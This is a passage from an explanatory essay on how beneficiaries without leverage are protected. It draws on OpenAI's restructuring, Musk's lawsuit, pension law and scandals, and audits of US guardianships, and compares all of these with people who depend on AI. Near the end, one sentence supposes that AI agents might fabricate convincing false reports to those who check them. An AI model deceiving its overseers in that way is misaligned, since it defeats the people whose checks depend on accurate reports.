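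The two attorneys general reviewed the plan together, and Delaware's hired her own financial adviser. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised version. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* lists Delaware's terms. Only the nonprofit can appoint and remove the new company's directors. The company must share the nonprofit's mission and put public safety ahead of its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit keeps access to OpenAI's research and resources, and Delaware's attorney general will receive advance notice of major changes to the company's governance. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's own terms, which also keep the nonprofit in control.

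This was a real improvement on the first plan, and no beneficiary had to withhold anything to get it. But the attorneys general were in a strong position because OpenAI wanted to complete the restructuring and they could have sued to stop it. Now that it is complete, they will have less to bargain with unless they are willing to sue. Not For Private Gain's *November update* says the coalition intends to watch whether OpenAI keeps its word, and quotes Delaware's attorney general as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

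The arrangement also depends on OpenAI's nonprofit using its powers. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to LAist. Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest, so directors who put safety first could cost them a great deal of money. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), critics worried that the nonprofit would control the company in name only. OpenAI did not answer the reporters' questions about what would keep the nonprofit independent.

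Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who put $38 million into it in its early years, tried to enforce its mission himself. He accused OpenAI's leaders of breaching a charitable trust by turning it into a moneymaking business. If he had won, the court could have made OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026), and the money would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him. He also wanted the court to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and break up the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had given the money with no strings attached and so had no charitable trust to enforce.

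The court dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI as untimely without deciding who was right. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that the judge had twice refused to dismiss the case over the deadline before trial, because the two sides disagreed about when the three years began.

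Few would-be enforcers will be better placed than Musk, who had helped found the charity and could afford any lawyer. But he had also founded a rival AI company, so his interests were not the same as humanity's. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, his defeat left open whether donors have standing to challenge this kind of conversion. The American Bazaar reported that he told his followers he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Unless an appeal succeeds, the dismissal stands, and the two attorneys general are the only outsiders with a clear right to hold OpenAI to its mission on humanity's behalf.

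## Whether pension funds serve the members whose money they hold

A pension fund is like the widow's trust, except that it may have a million beneficiaries. American pension and benefit plans for private-sector workers hold an estimated $14.6 trillion for 155 million people, according to the Employee Benefits Security Administration (EBSA), the US Labor Department agency that polices them. Few of these people could judge the managers who invest their money. Retirees also cannot strike or threaten to resign, so their position is close to that of people whose work AI has replaced.

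Pensioners may still benefit from current workers' leverage, because most funds serve both groups, and an employer that cheated its pensioners would alarm staff who could leave.

Pension plans come in two main kinds. A defined-benefit plan promises each member a set income for life, usually based on salary and years of service, and the employer must add money if the investments do badly. A defined-contribution plan, such as the American 401(k), gives each member an account, and the member bears any losses. Most people with a defined-benefit pension receive what their employer promised. The rules that make this likely are fairly recent, and lawmakers wrote them after some large failures.

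### A promise without enough money behind it

The carmaker Studebaker closed its main plant, in South Bend, Indiana, in 1963 and then ended the pension plan for its hourly workers. About 3,600 older, retired workers received their full benefits, according to the PBGC, the federal pension insurer whose origins go back to this case. The plan had little left for anyone else. Business Insurance (2014) reports that 4,500 people who were still working and had served long enough to earn a pension got about 15 cents on each dollar they were owed.

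Studebaker's pension fund ran short without any theft, because an employer could promise pensions first and save for them over the following decades, and Studebaker closed its plant before it had finished saving. According to LexisNexis, an employer could at that time legally end a plan without funding all the benefits people had already earned.

The retirees did best, although they had the least leverage. They could not strike, but under the plan's rules they were paid first, and workers who had been able to strike until the plant closed got what remained. So a rule that people agree on in advance can protect those who later have nothing to bargain with. But the retirees had leverage when the plan was made, because their union negotiated it while the company needed their work.

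The same union, the United Auto Workers, also did much to change the law. *The Most Glorious Story of Failure in the Business* (Wooten, 2001) describes how an earlier failure at the carmaker Packard convinced the union's president that members needed protection against default. The union developed a proposal for pension insurance in the early 1960s, and the Studebaker closure gave it a chance to put the idea before Congress. President Ford signed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) in September 1974, more than ten years after the plant closed.

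ERISA made private employers set money aside as their pension promises built up. It required plans to hold their assets in trust and report on their finances, and it imposed fiduciary duties on the people in charge. It also created the PBGC, which collects premiums from defined-benefit plans and pays members' pensions, up to a limit, when a plan fails. Campbell points out in *Happy 50th to ERISA!* that the law does not cover public employees.

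### An owner who could reach the money

Robert Maxwell, who controlled the British newspaper publisher Mirror Group, also controlled the company that managed its pension fund's investments. When his private businesses ran short of cash, he used shares that belonged to the pension funds as security for bank loans. After he died at sea in November 1991, investigators found that hundreds of millions of pounds were missing from the funds. Banks and advisers later agreed to a settlement that replaced much of the money.

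British trust law already forbade what Maxwell did. The fund's trustees had a duty to stop him, but he was a trustee himself, as well as the employer and, in effect, the investment manager. The Pensions Act 1995 was meant to put more people between an employer and the money.

| Protection | ERISA (US, 1974) | Pensions Act 1995 (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assets | Plans must hold assets in trust, and the law restricts deals with insiders | Trustees must keep scheme money in a separate account, and may invest little of it in the employer's business |
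| Funding | Employers must make minimum contributions | Schemes must meet a minimum funding requirement |
| Insurance | The PBGC pays pensions, up to a limit, when a plan fails | Compensation for dishonesty when the employer is insolvent |
| Regulator | Mainly the Labor Department | A new pensions regulator, to which auditors and actuaries must report serious breaches |
| Members on the board | No general requirement | Members could normally nominate at least a third of trustees |

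Each law dealt best with the scandal that had led to it. After the Maxwell scandal, Parliament arranged compensation for theft but not for cases where an honest employer ran out of money. When the steelmaker Allied Steel and Wire collapsed in 2002, its workers were in much the same position as Studebaker's. Britain legislated for a general insurance fund only in 2004, thirty years after the United States. Legislators who respond only to past failures will be slow to protect people against agents who can think of new ones.

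### Members on the board

The British rule on nominations is based on the idea that a trustee who belongs to the fund has a personal reason to guard it. American state and city pension funds make it possible to test this idea, because their boards combine politicians, fund members and people from the general public in widely varying proportions.

Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018), in *Political Representation and Governance*, compared how well these boards chose private equity investments, using data on 212 pension funds and 13,559 investments from 1990 to 2011. Private equity here means funds that buy companies, property or stakes in start-ups and do not trade on a stock exchange. These investments suit the comparison because good and bad choices lead to very different returns, and because each has a start date that shows who was on the board at the time.

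Some plan members are appointed to the board, often by an official who picks from several candidates the members nominate. If a board of ten replaces one of these appointed members with a politician appointed by another official, the annual return on its private equity, after fees, is on average 0.9 percentage points lower. The return is 0.5 points lower if the replacement is an official who sits on the board by right, such as the state treasurer, and 0.2 to 0.4 points lower if the replacement is a member elected by other members.

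These differences compound over time. At 10% a year, $100 million grows to $259 million in ten years. At 9.1% it grows to $239 million, and at 9.7%, about what the result for an elected member would imply, it grows to $252 million.

Politicians and elected members seem to do badly for different reasons. The politicians had fairly good financial backgrounds, but their boards put more money into funds based in their own state, and those funds returned less. Investing locally may win votes. For a $10 billion pension fund, an extra $100,000 in campaign contributions from the finance industry to board members was also associated with a return 0.24 percentage points lower. The elected members' weaker results largely disappear after adjusting for financial experience. In May 2014, for example, a school band director and a middle-school teacher proposed the motions that committed up to $20 million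 of the Illinois teachers' fund to a venture capital fund.

Financial training did not protect pension fund members in Connecticut. The state treasurer, Paul Silvester, had an MBA and had been an investment banker, but he took bribes to steer pension money to certain private equity funds. One of them received $27.5 million from the state's pension funds in 1998 and returned about 8 cents on the dollar.

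Poor returns are unlikely to be the reason some boards have many politicians, because most states fixed the make-up of their boards decades ago. Texas set the make-up of its teachers' fund board in 1974, well before private equity became a large part of pension portfolios. States that give politicians many seats might also differ in other ways, but the 2016 draft of the study found the same pattern among funds within a single state.

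### How a fund can look richer than it is

Boards also decide how to value what the fund owes, which lets them hide a shortfall. A fund calculates how much money it needs today to make a future payment by assuming a rate of growth, called the discount rate. Suppose it will owe pensioners $100 million in ten years, whatever rate it assumes, and has $40 million now. At a discount rate of 8%, it needs $46 million today, so it can report that it is 86% funded. At 1.8%, the yield on ten-year US government bonds in 2012, it needs $84 million and is only 48% funded.

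Canadian, European and private American funds have to base the rate they use to discount future pension payments mainly on the yields of safe bonds. American public funds could use the return they expected on their own investments. A board that bought riskier assets could therefore assume a higher return, report a smaller shortfall and ask the state for less money.

*Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates* (Andonov, Bauer and Cremers, 2016) tested whether boards did this, using data on more than 850 defined-benefit funds from 1990 to 2012. Funds normally take less risk as more of their members retire, because they will soon have to pay out. Outside the American public sector, funds with 10 percentage points more retirees held 1.67 points less in shares and other risky assets, but American public funds with 10 points more retirees held 5.93 points more. As bond yields fell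 by about 5 points, the American public funds moved roughly 15% of their portfolios into risky assets and kept their discount rates at around 8%, while private American funds cut theirs from 8.2% to 4.4%.

The extra risk did not bring higher returns. American public funds earned about half a percentage point a year less than market indices for the kinds of asset they held, while the other groups did not underperform theirs on average. A fund that earned 6.5% a year instead of 7% would have 13% less after thirty years. The study cannot show how much of the gap comes from the accounting rules, because the managers may have been less skilled.

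The researchers also had board data for 113 of the public funds. Boards made up entirely of politicians put about 10 percentage points more into risky assets than boards with no politicians, and used a discount rate about half a point higher. A high rate lets politicians spend money today that would otherwise go to the pension fund, and leaves later officeholders to pay the bill. New York's state fund raised its assumed return from 8% to 8.75% in 1989, which saved the state $325 million a year in contributions and helped balance its budget.

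Boards with more elected members also took more risk and earned less, though they did not use higher discount rates. The elected members may have been serving their voters. If risky investments do well, older members may get better pensions, and if they do badly, the state has to make up the shortfall first. Taxpayers and younger members carry most of the risk. So today's beneficiaries can use their influence on the board at the expense of people who are not represented on it, including people not yet born.

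Both studies weaken the case for relying on elected trustees to get good returns, but neither measures whether elected trustees prevent theft. An ordinary employee with access to the accounts might have asked where the Mirror Group shares had gone. Inexperience is also easier to fix than disloyalty. An elected trustee could get help from an AI adviser, as long as the adviser was loyal to the members.

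Even a board with many elected members can miss corruption among the executives it oversees. Members of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, elect six of its thirteen board members. Fred Buenrostro, its chief executive from 2002 to 2008, took more than $200,000 in bribes from Alfred Villalobos, a former board member whom investment firms paid to help them win the fund's business. Buenrostro pleaded guilty in 2014 and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. Villalobos died before his trial. CalPERS kept paying pensions in full, so pensioners had no reduced payments to complain about.

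### Who can take a fund to court

That last point can determine whether anyone may sue. James Thole and Sherry Smith, retired employees of U.S. Bank, accused the people running the bank's defined-benefit plan of disloyalty and carelessness that had cost the plan more than $748 million. A trial court held that they had standing to sue. The bank then paid enough into the plan to raise its funding above the legal minimum.

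In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the retirees. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court protects defined-benefit plan fiduciaries from lawsuits*, the majority reasoned that Thole and Smith had no real stake in the case because they had received every payment due to them and would go on receiving the same amount whether they won or lost. ERISA allows members to sue over a breach of duty, but the majority held that Congress cannot give standing to people who have suffered no concrete injury.

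The majority thought that others would make the managers do their duty. Employers have to cover any deficit, so they and their shareholders lose money when a plan is badly run, and the Labor Department can sue. This is reasonable while the employer is solvent and has done nothing wrong. But it leaves pensioners relying on the employer they may be complaining about and on a department that, as the government told the court, cannot ensure that every fiduciary obeys the law. The dissenting judges pointed out that about 35 million people had pensions of this kind, and that traditional trust law lets beneficiaries sue a disloyal trustee even if the trust has lost nothing.

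The court left open whether members could sue over mismanagement so bad that both plan and employer were likely to fail. By then there might be little left to recover. The same problem could arise with a public fund that held AI wealth and paid everyone a fixed income. People might be unable to challenge the managers until the payments were in danger. Giving each person an account would make it easier to sue, because any loss would reduce their own balance, but they would also have to bear the losses that a fixed income would have shielded them from.

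Members of Cornell University's retirement plans won an important Supreme Court case in April 2025. They had sued over payments to two firms that provided services to the plans. ERISA forbids a plan to deal with insiders, which it defines broadly enough to include any company already providing services to the plan. A separate section permits such deals if the price is reasonable. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University*, the Court unanimously held that the members only had to allege a deal with an insider. Mann explains in *Justices clarify pleading rules for retirement-plan litigation* that Cornell then had to show that an exception applied.

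Like the rule against self-dealing in family trusts, this spares members from having to show at the outset that the price was unfair. But it makes weak cases easier to bring. One industry lawyer told Bloomberg Government that people could now sue every defined-contribution plan in the country and get past the first stage. Justice Alito, quoted by the pensions consultancy October Three, warned that defendants often settle cases they expect to win because gathering the evidence costs so much. The court suggested that judges could demand specific facts early on and penalise lawyers for hopeless claims.

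A government can also weaken the duties themselves. In July 2026 the Trump administration was planning a rule that would make employers less accountable for putting expensive or unproven investments in 401(k) plans, as Kiel (2026) reported in *Wall Street Wants to Change the Rules for Your 401(k)*. Financial firms want a larger share of the $10 trillion in those plans.

### What the regulator recovers

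The Labor Department can sue without the kind of standing that Thole lacked. In fiscal year 2025, its Employee Benefits Security Administration (EBSA) recovered $1.4 billion for plans and their members, close to the $1.384 billion it recovered in 2024 and the $1.435 billion in 2023 (BenefitsPRO, 2026). About half came from investigations, and a third from advisers who took up individual complaints. The agency also had 15 fiduciaries removed, and its criminal investigations led to 45 convictions.

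The largest single item was $512.5 million, or about $64,000 each, for 8,015 people who had left an employer without collecting pensions they were owed. Many former employees do not know what they are owed, and companies lose track of them. Although they have no leverage over an employer they left years ago, an official found their money. This is some of the best evidence that an outside enforcer can help people who would never have complained.

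But the agency is small for its task. The $1.4 billion amounts to about one cent for every $100 in the plans it oversees, which could mean that most managers are honest or that EBSA misses most of what goes wrong. It closed 878 civil investigations in a year and is responsible for about 4.2 million plans, counting health plans. At that rate, the average plan would be investigated about once in 4,700 years. EBSA does not choose plans at random, however, and 63% of its investigations led to payments or other corrections. That suggests it chooses its targets well, but also that it would find more problems if it investigated more plans.

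The Department of Labor's benefits agency may soon scrutinize pension funds less. *House Dems want DOL's benefits agency to answer for 'drastic' enforcement cuts* (Bracken, 2026) reported in October that Democrats on the House committee for education and the workforce had written to question staff reductions at the agency, which they said could compromise ERISA. The Supreme Court had pointed to the department when it told retirees that they did not need to sue for themselves.

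### When there is not enough money

ERISA and the PBGC do not protect public employees' pensions, but many of these employees have a state constitution that forbids cuts to pensions they have earned. These bans have often worked. After Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, its chief executive proposed laying off 1,000 people and cutting the budget by 40%, yet the county's pensioners received everything they were owed. When Illinois tried to reduce its employees' pensions, the state's supreme court struck down the law.

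Governments have found it easier to stop raising pensions than to cut them. Rhode Island and New Jersey both passed laws in 2011 that suspended cost-of-living increases until their funds were in better shape. If prices rise by 2% a year, a pension that never increases loses about a third of its purchasing power in twenty years, although the freeze looks mild because the monthly payment stays the same.

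Michigan's constitution also protected public pensions. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013, and in December a judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut pensions anyway. Under the plan he approved in 2014, most retired city workers lost 4.5% of their pensions and all future cost-of-living increases. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions but lost more than half of their increases.

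The cuts would have been much deeper if the state, several charitable foundations and donors to the city's art museum had not put in hundreds of millions of dollars. In return, the museum's collection passed to an independent charity, so creditors could not force a sale. Some of the city's financial creditors had more money and better lawyers than the pensioners but recovered a far smaller share of what they were owed. The pensioners did well for people whose constitutional protection had just failed, but largely because outsiders sympathised with them or wanted to save the paintings, and they had no legal right to the money those outsiders gave.

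The Central States pension fund, which covers truck drivers and other members of the Teamsters union, came closer to complete failure. The union and the employers each choose half of its trustees. In the 1960s and 1970s those trustees lent money to casinos with links to organised crime, until the government sued and a court settlement in 1982 put independent managers in charge of the investments. Even better management could not save the fund, because many trucking companies closed after Congress deregulated the industry in 1980, leaving fewer employers to pay in for a growing number of retirees.

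Of these failures, this one is most like what would happen under full automation. A fund that relies on contributions from current workers will run short as their jobs disappear, even if its managers invest honestly. A fund meant to support people after AI has taken their jobs would need to own enough capital beforehand.

Insurance would not have helped Central States members much. The PBGC guarantees smaller pensions in plans shared by many employers than in single-company plans. It would pay someone with thirty years' service at most about $13,000 a year, and its insurance fund for shared plans was heading for insolvency. In 2015 the trustees asked for permission to cut pensions, and the Treasury refused. Congress created a rescue programme in 2021, and in December 2022 the government announced that Central States would receive nearly $36 billion, enough to avoid cuts of about 60% for more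 than 350,000 workers and retirees.

By October 2026, Education & Workforce Committee Democrats were crediting their party with saving more than 1.8 million pensions. The pensioners could not have won the money for this in court, because nobody had a right to it until Congress voted for it. They were voters, and many belonged to a union that still had working members.

Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reports that 22 pension plans that had already shut down accuse the PBGC of unlawfully withholding $450 million in rescue money by leaving them on a waiting list with no end date.

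## What guardianship records show about people who cannot complain

An adult under guardianship may have nobody to defend their interests, unlike the Teamsters' pensioners, who had votes and, in many cases, a union. Grace Brown lost most of her money before anyone with power objected. Systematic reviews of court files, where they exist, are better evidence than her case of how often that happens.

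### How an adult becomes a ward

A guardianship usually begins when a relative, a care home or someone else with an interest in an adult's welfare petitions a court. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018) describes what normally happens next. The court asks a medical professional for a report and holds a hearing, which may last only a few minutes. If the judge finds that the adult lacks the capacity to make decisions, the court appoints a guardian and lists the guardian's powers, and the adult becomes a ward.

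Wards can lose the right to sign contracts, vote, marry, sell their homes, make medical decisions, or choose where to live and whom to see. States differ in how much they take away. In Minnesota, a court may give a guardian only the powers for which the adult has shown a need, and guardians must tell wards about their right to vote, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardianship of Adults* (2025). Under a full order, though, a ward loses nearly all of these rights. The Senate committee thought that perhaps only prison or civil commitment takes away more liberty.

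Guardians who are relatives usually serve without pay. Professional guardians generally charge the ward's estate, and in Minnesota the county may pay if the ward has no money. A ward's money can pay for legal work that the ward would have opposed. *Guardianships* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a professional guardian in Washington state who hid a man's will, then earned $20,000 in legal fees by filing motions that contradicted his written wishes. She received a disciplinary letter and continued to serve as guardian to 86 adults.

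The court that appoints a guardian is also supposed to supervise them. Guardians usually list what the ward owns soon after the appointment, then report every year on the ward's money or condition. If something looks wrong, the judge can demand an explanation, order repayment or remove the guardian, but the main document the judge sees each year is the guardian's own report.

### Why a ward's complaint carries little weight

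A ward who suspects a guardian of mismanagement may be unable to hire a lawyer, unlike someone who suspects a bank of mismanaging a family trust. The ward may have lost the right to sign a contract, and the guardian may control the money for the fee. The guardian may also decide where the ward lives and who can visit, so fewer people hear about a problem.

The court order also makes people less likely to believe a ward. A judge has already found that this person cannot make sound decisions, and a complaint about the guardian can look like further proof. One former ward told Minnesota's auditors that it was hard to find anyone who would take them seriously. Courts have also appointed guardians for people who did not need them, including many of the oil-rich Osage.

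People who lost their economic leverage to AI would have no guardianship order against them. But if they disputed the judgement of a system that was usually right, others might still assume they had misunderstood.

Some wards have no chance to object even at the start. In Nevada, the professional guardian April Parks obtained a court order making her the guardian of an older couple without advance notice to them or their adult daughter. She moved them to a nursing home and sold their property. Notice should have been the first check, because people who do not know about a hearing cannot tell the judge their side. The order also gave Parks control of the couple's money and home, which left them little means to fight it.

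*The New Yorker* brought the couple's story to national attention. Prosecutors charged Parks and her colleagues with more than 200 felonies and accused them of exploiting over 150 people. Parks later pleaded guilty to some of the charges. The couple had a daughter who could speak for them, but many wards have no one who can do that.

### Twenty cases in which the checks failed

GAO's investigators looked for cases from the previous 15 years in which a guardian was guilty of a crime or liable for misconduct. In the 20 cases they chose, from 15 states and the District of Columbia, guardians had improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million from 158 people.

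The worst case was in Kansas, where a licensed social worker and his wife, a nurse, ran an unlicensed group home for people with serious mental illness. He was one resident's guardian, conservator, landlord and therapist. He was also her representative payee, which means a federal agency sent him her benefits to spend on her behalf. For almost two decades, the couple forced residents into sexual acts and billed Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, for these acts as therapy. They took nearly $250,000 from that resident alone.

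Several checks could have stopped the couple but did not. The state court either did not know about the husband's other roles or did not question them. A federal court later found that he had never filed the accounts he owed the state court and the Social Security Administration. The couple's professional licences did not protect the residents either. The authorities finally began to investigate after children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The judge who sentenced the wife was convinced that the home would otherwise still have been open.

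Courts failed to supervise the guardian in 12 of the 20 cases. In Colorado, an accountant acting as conservator filed no interim financial reports for three years, and court examiners told the family that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the problem. Legal knowledge did not protect a retired judge in New York, whose estate fell from several million dollars to almost nothing in six years. His guardian had declared bankruptcy three years before the court appointed her, and the court renewed her appointment six times in three years.

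In 11 cases, courts and federal agencies failed to tell each other what they knew. In one, a North Carolina guardian took $332,730 from one man over 14 years. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended payments to the guardian when he had not filed accounts for two years and resumed them when he did, but it never told the local court about the problem.

All of this evidence concerns guardians who were caught, and GAO favoured cases with professional guardians or large losses, so the 12 cases of poor supervision don't imply that courts neglect 60% of guardianships. They show that a check can exist in law for years without anyone carrying it out.

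GAO also tested how hard it was to qualify as a guardian. Its investigators invented two applicants. One had $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a poor credit score, and the other had a dead person's Social Security number. Both obtained certificates in New York and North Carolina and met the requirements in Illinois and in Nevada, where Parks worked. Nobody checked their credit or qualifications, and the examiners who asked for identification accepted false driving licences. New York required a one-day course with no test.

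The investigators tested some of the easier programmes. They picked four of the 13 states with certification programmes and avoided those that took fingerprints or required lengthy training. A certificate also does not make anyone a guardian, since a judge still has to appoint them. But a judge who sees a certificate may assume that somebody has already checked the applicant.

Catching a dishonest guardian did not necessarily bring the money back because, as with trustees, a court cannot collect what the guardian has already spent. The Colorado accountant stole $2 million from a 101-year-old woman. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay over $2.5 million, of which he had paid $4,366 by June 2010. A Missouri taxi driver with a conviction for armed robbery became guardian to a retired antiques dealer, kept him in a basement and embezzled more than $640,000. The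 driver had repaid nothing.

Bonds reduce this problem. A bond is a company's promise to repay the ward, up to a limit, if the guardian causes a loss. In the District of Columbia, a lawyer let her secretary manage two wards' accounts, and the secretary stole nearly $50,000 and disappeared. The court ordered $97,000 in restitution, including rent the lawyer had failed to collect, and bond companies paid all but $27,000. Bonds also give the company a reason to check the guardian's finances. They work only if courts make sure guardians have them, and GAO found that courts did not always do so.

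### Why the national totals do not give a rate of abuse

The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit, estimates that the United States has about 1.3 million adult guardianship cases and $50 billion in assets under guardianship. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on Aging published these figures in 2018. They work out to an average of roughly $38,000 per case, although many wards have almost nothing and a few have millions.

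GAO's 158 victims can't be used to estimate how many wards are victimized, because GAO picked 20 cases to study and was not trying to count victims. Dividing 158 by 1.3 million wards gives a low rate, about one in 8,000, but that rate depends mostly on how many cases are included. Adding the people Parks and her colleagues allegedly exploited would almost double the number of victims, and a single lawyer gave GAO information on more than 300 alleged cases.

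The 1.3 million figure is also an estimate. GAO had found earlier that many courts did not track how many guardianships they were supposed to monitor. GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) concluded that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown because nobody had reliable figures for the number of guardians, older wards or cases of abuse. The National Center on Elder Abuse adds that there may be no record of how often courts remove guardians for misconduct.

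In one 2014 survey, 64% of courts had acted against at least one guardian for misconduct in the previous three years, but this figure doesn't show how common misconduct is. A court that disciplined one guardian in a thousand would count the same as one that disciplined half of them, and a court that never looked for misconduct would appear to have none.

### What auditors find when they open the files

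A better way to find out is to check files whether or not anyone has complained. Minnesota began checking wards' finances this way after a scandal in 2005. One county found that a professional conservator was exploiting her clients and removed her from cases there. She kept working in other counties because the counties had no reliable way to share what they knew. Prosecutors eventually charged her with stealing from ten people.

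The state moved all conservators to an online accounting system and then, in 2012, hired a team of auditors. An auditor compares the conservator's account with bank statements, cheques, receipts and tax returns, and considers whether the spending suits the ward's circumstances. This takes eight hours on average, though a complicated estate can take more than 40. Cate Boyko, the programme's manager, gave results for the first ten months of 2016 in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*.

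| What the auditor found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No problems | 17% |
| Minor errors, such as an expense in the wrong category | 48% |
| Several accounting errors but no concern about loss or misuse | 23% |
| Possible loss, loans from the ward, unapproved or unsuitable spending, or a conservator's money mixed with the ward's | 12% |

Some of the worst accounts were hard to explain innocently. A man with a brain injury who lived in a nursing home had apparently paid for nail salons and women's clothes. Another nursing-home resident, who had no driving licence, had bought a pickup truck with expensive accessories. One conservator created an invoice for a prepaid funeral that did not exist.

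But the 12% is not a rate of theft, because it could include conservators who paid for something sensible without asking the court. At that time the programme audited every first annual account above $3,000, later accounts before a periodic court hearing, and any account that worried local staff. Those staff referrals would push the rate up. The figure could also miss some theft, since some conservators may start stealing only after their first year and a skilful forgery could fool an auditor.

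In a different count, the Minnesota Judicial Branch found concerns in nearly 14% of audited cases. By either count, auditors had serious concerns about roughly one account in eight, and few of the wards involved could have raised those concerns themselves.

Texas took a cheaper approach. Three employees with a budget of $250,000 reviewed more than 27,000 guardianship cases in 27 counties, at about $9 a case. By April 2018 they had found that 43% did not comply with reporting requirements. They also regularly found unauthorised withdrawals, gifts to relatives and expenses without receipts, although the Senate committee's account does not give the share of cases affected.

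A court would use a guardian's annual report to discover a theft, so in more than two in five of the Texas cases the court lacked some of the evidence it relied on. A missing report is still much less serious than a missing $50,000. In most of the cases that broke the rules, the guardian was a relative or friend, and many were probably bad at paperwork.

These checks cost little compared with the money at risk. Minnesota's auditors at one point monitored the assets of 4,600 people, worth more than $720 million, or about $157,000 each. If an auditor's time cost $100 an hour, an average audit would cost $800, or about 0.5% of the average person's assets. For a ward with $5,000, the same audit would cost 16% of their assets, which helps to explain why the state does not fully audit every small account. According to the Minnesota Judicial Branch, the programme now audits all first accounts and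 regularly audits later ones above $10,000. A separate programme reviews the smaller ones.

### Minnesota checks money better than care

Minnesota's auditors examine only what conservators do with money. The state has much weaker checks on guardians, who decide where wards live and what medical care they receive. In 2025 the state's legislative auditor reported on a sample of 62 guardianships. Guardians had filed only 74 of 260 annual reports on time. In half the cases they had never filed a report on time, and one report was 785 days late.

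Many reports contained little information. Some guardians described the ward's condition as "happy" or wrote that there had been no changes. State law requires guardians to report on the ward's condition, but not on how often they were in contact with the ward. One judicial officer saw some value in a guardian filing anything at all: "That way you at least know people are still alive". A former guardian told the auditors that the reports would have been easy to manipulate.

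Guardians who ignored the rules rarely faced consequences. The law requires courts to order guardians to explain any report that is more than 60 days late, but courts did so for only 8 of the 50 reports that guardians eventually filed that late. In the 62 cases, courts removed only one guardian for poor performance. Another guardian ignored a court notice, attended one hearing and missed the next two, after which the court issued an arrest warrant. Seventeen months after the report was due, the guardian had still not filed it and remained the ward's only guardian.

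A sample of 62 is small, and a late report does not mean that a ward is suffering. It is more worrying that the courts mostly wait for wards or other people to report problems. Defending this to the auditors, one court staff member said that it was not the courts' duty to look for issues, and another said that courts have to remain neutral.

That makes sense in an ordinary lawsuit, because each side watches the other and tells the judge what it finds. In a guardianship, only one side may be able to speak. The state's complaint office received 245 complaints in almost two years, while about 30,400 adults had private guardians. That is fewer than one complaint for every hundred wards. Most wards may have been content, or they may not have known how to complain, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

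Judges also lack information when they appoint guardians. In the legislative auditor's survey, 84% of judicial officers said they rarely or never learned beforehand whether a proposed guardian had failed to meet requirements in other cases, and more than half said the same about whether another court had removed the person for cause. Minnesota had begun auditing conservators partly because counties did not share such information, yet judges appointing guardians still had much the same problem twenty years after that scandal.

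Spending on oversight is low. The courts estimated that they spent $2.7 million in a year on guardianship review teams, complaints and managing a related grant. That is about $90 for each adult with a private guardian, not counting judges' time and other routine court work.

Money is also easier to check than care. An auditor can compare a conservator's account with a bank statement, but to learn whether a ward is lonely or would rather live somewhere else, somebody has to visit and ask. People who depended on AI systems might have the same difficulty. They could probably use software to check that their income had arrived, but it would be harder to tell whether the systems were making good decisions about their lives.

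### What reforms have achieved

Reporters and officials have described these problems for more than forty years. A Florida grand jury criticised how courts monitored guardians in 1982. In 1987 the Associated Press published a national investigation of guardianship, and many states changed their laws. Thirty years later, the Senate committee was still asking courts to run criminal background checks on every prospective guardian.

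One remedy is to give wards lawyers. Since 2017, Nevada has required courts to appoint a lawyer for any adult facing guardianship who does not hire one. That could help people like the couple in the Parks case, as long as the lawyer hears about the petition in time. The requirement does less for someone whose guardian starts stealing five years later. Wards in Minnesota have a right to a lawyer in any court proceeding, but a member of an advocacy group told the legislative auditor that it can be difficult to find one willing to help end a guardianship.

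Professional audits have the best supporting evidence. The Minnesota Judicial Branch's *Minnesota's conservator auditing program highlighted during United States Senate hearing* (2016) reports that audits led to court orders for repayment, the removal of conservators and criminal convictions. In one case, auditors noticed that spending from a brain-injured man's account had risen 58% in a year and included purchases at a beachwear shop. The court replaced his daughter as conservator and ordered her to repay $24,746, according to the Star Tribune.

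Some conservators returned money soon after learning an audit was coming. They presumably knew something was wrong, and the prospect of an expert reading the accounts made them act. Neither the courts nor Boyko gave a total for the money recovered or compared losses before and after the programme began. The audits clearly catch some abuse, but how much they prevent is unknown.

With electronic accounts, auditors can focus on the riskiest cases. Minnesota's software flags suspicious entries. Researchers at the National Center for State Courts also used a year of audit results to identify ten signs that an account would receive the worst grade, and in 2016 Minnesota was preparing to test them. Other states tried to adopt the system, but by 2018 none had succeeded, mainly for lack of money.

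Software that checks a guardian's own figures can still miss fraud if the guardian invents them, as prosecutors say Gregory Oveross did in California. The National Center for State Courts has developed a pilot project in which a monitoring company would watch wards' bank accounts directly and alert the court to suspicious transactions. AI agents could produce convincing false reports more easily than any human guardian, so whoever checked them would also need a source of information that the agents did not control.

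Supported decision-making is an alternative to guardianship in which an adult chooses trusted people to explain options and help with decisions, but keeps the legal right to decide. A woman with a mild intellectual disability might ask her brother to go through a lease with her, and then sign it herself. If he gave bad advice, she could turn to someone else, whereas if he were her guardian, she would have to persuade a judge to remove him.

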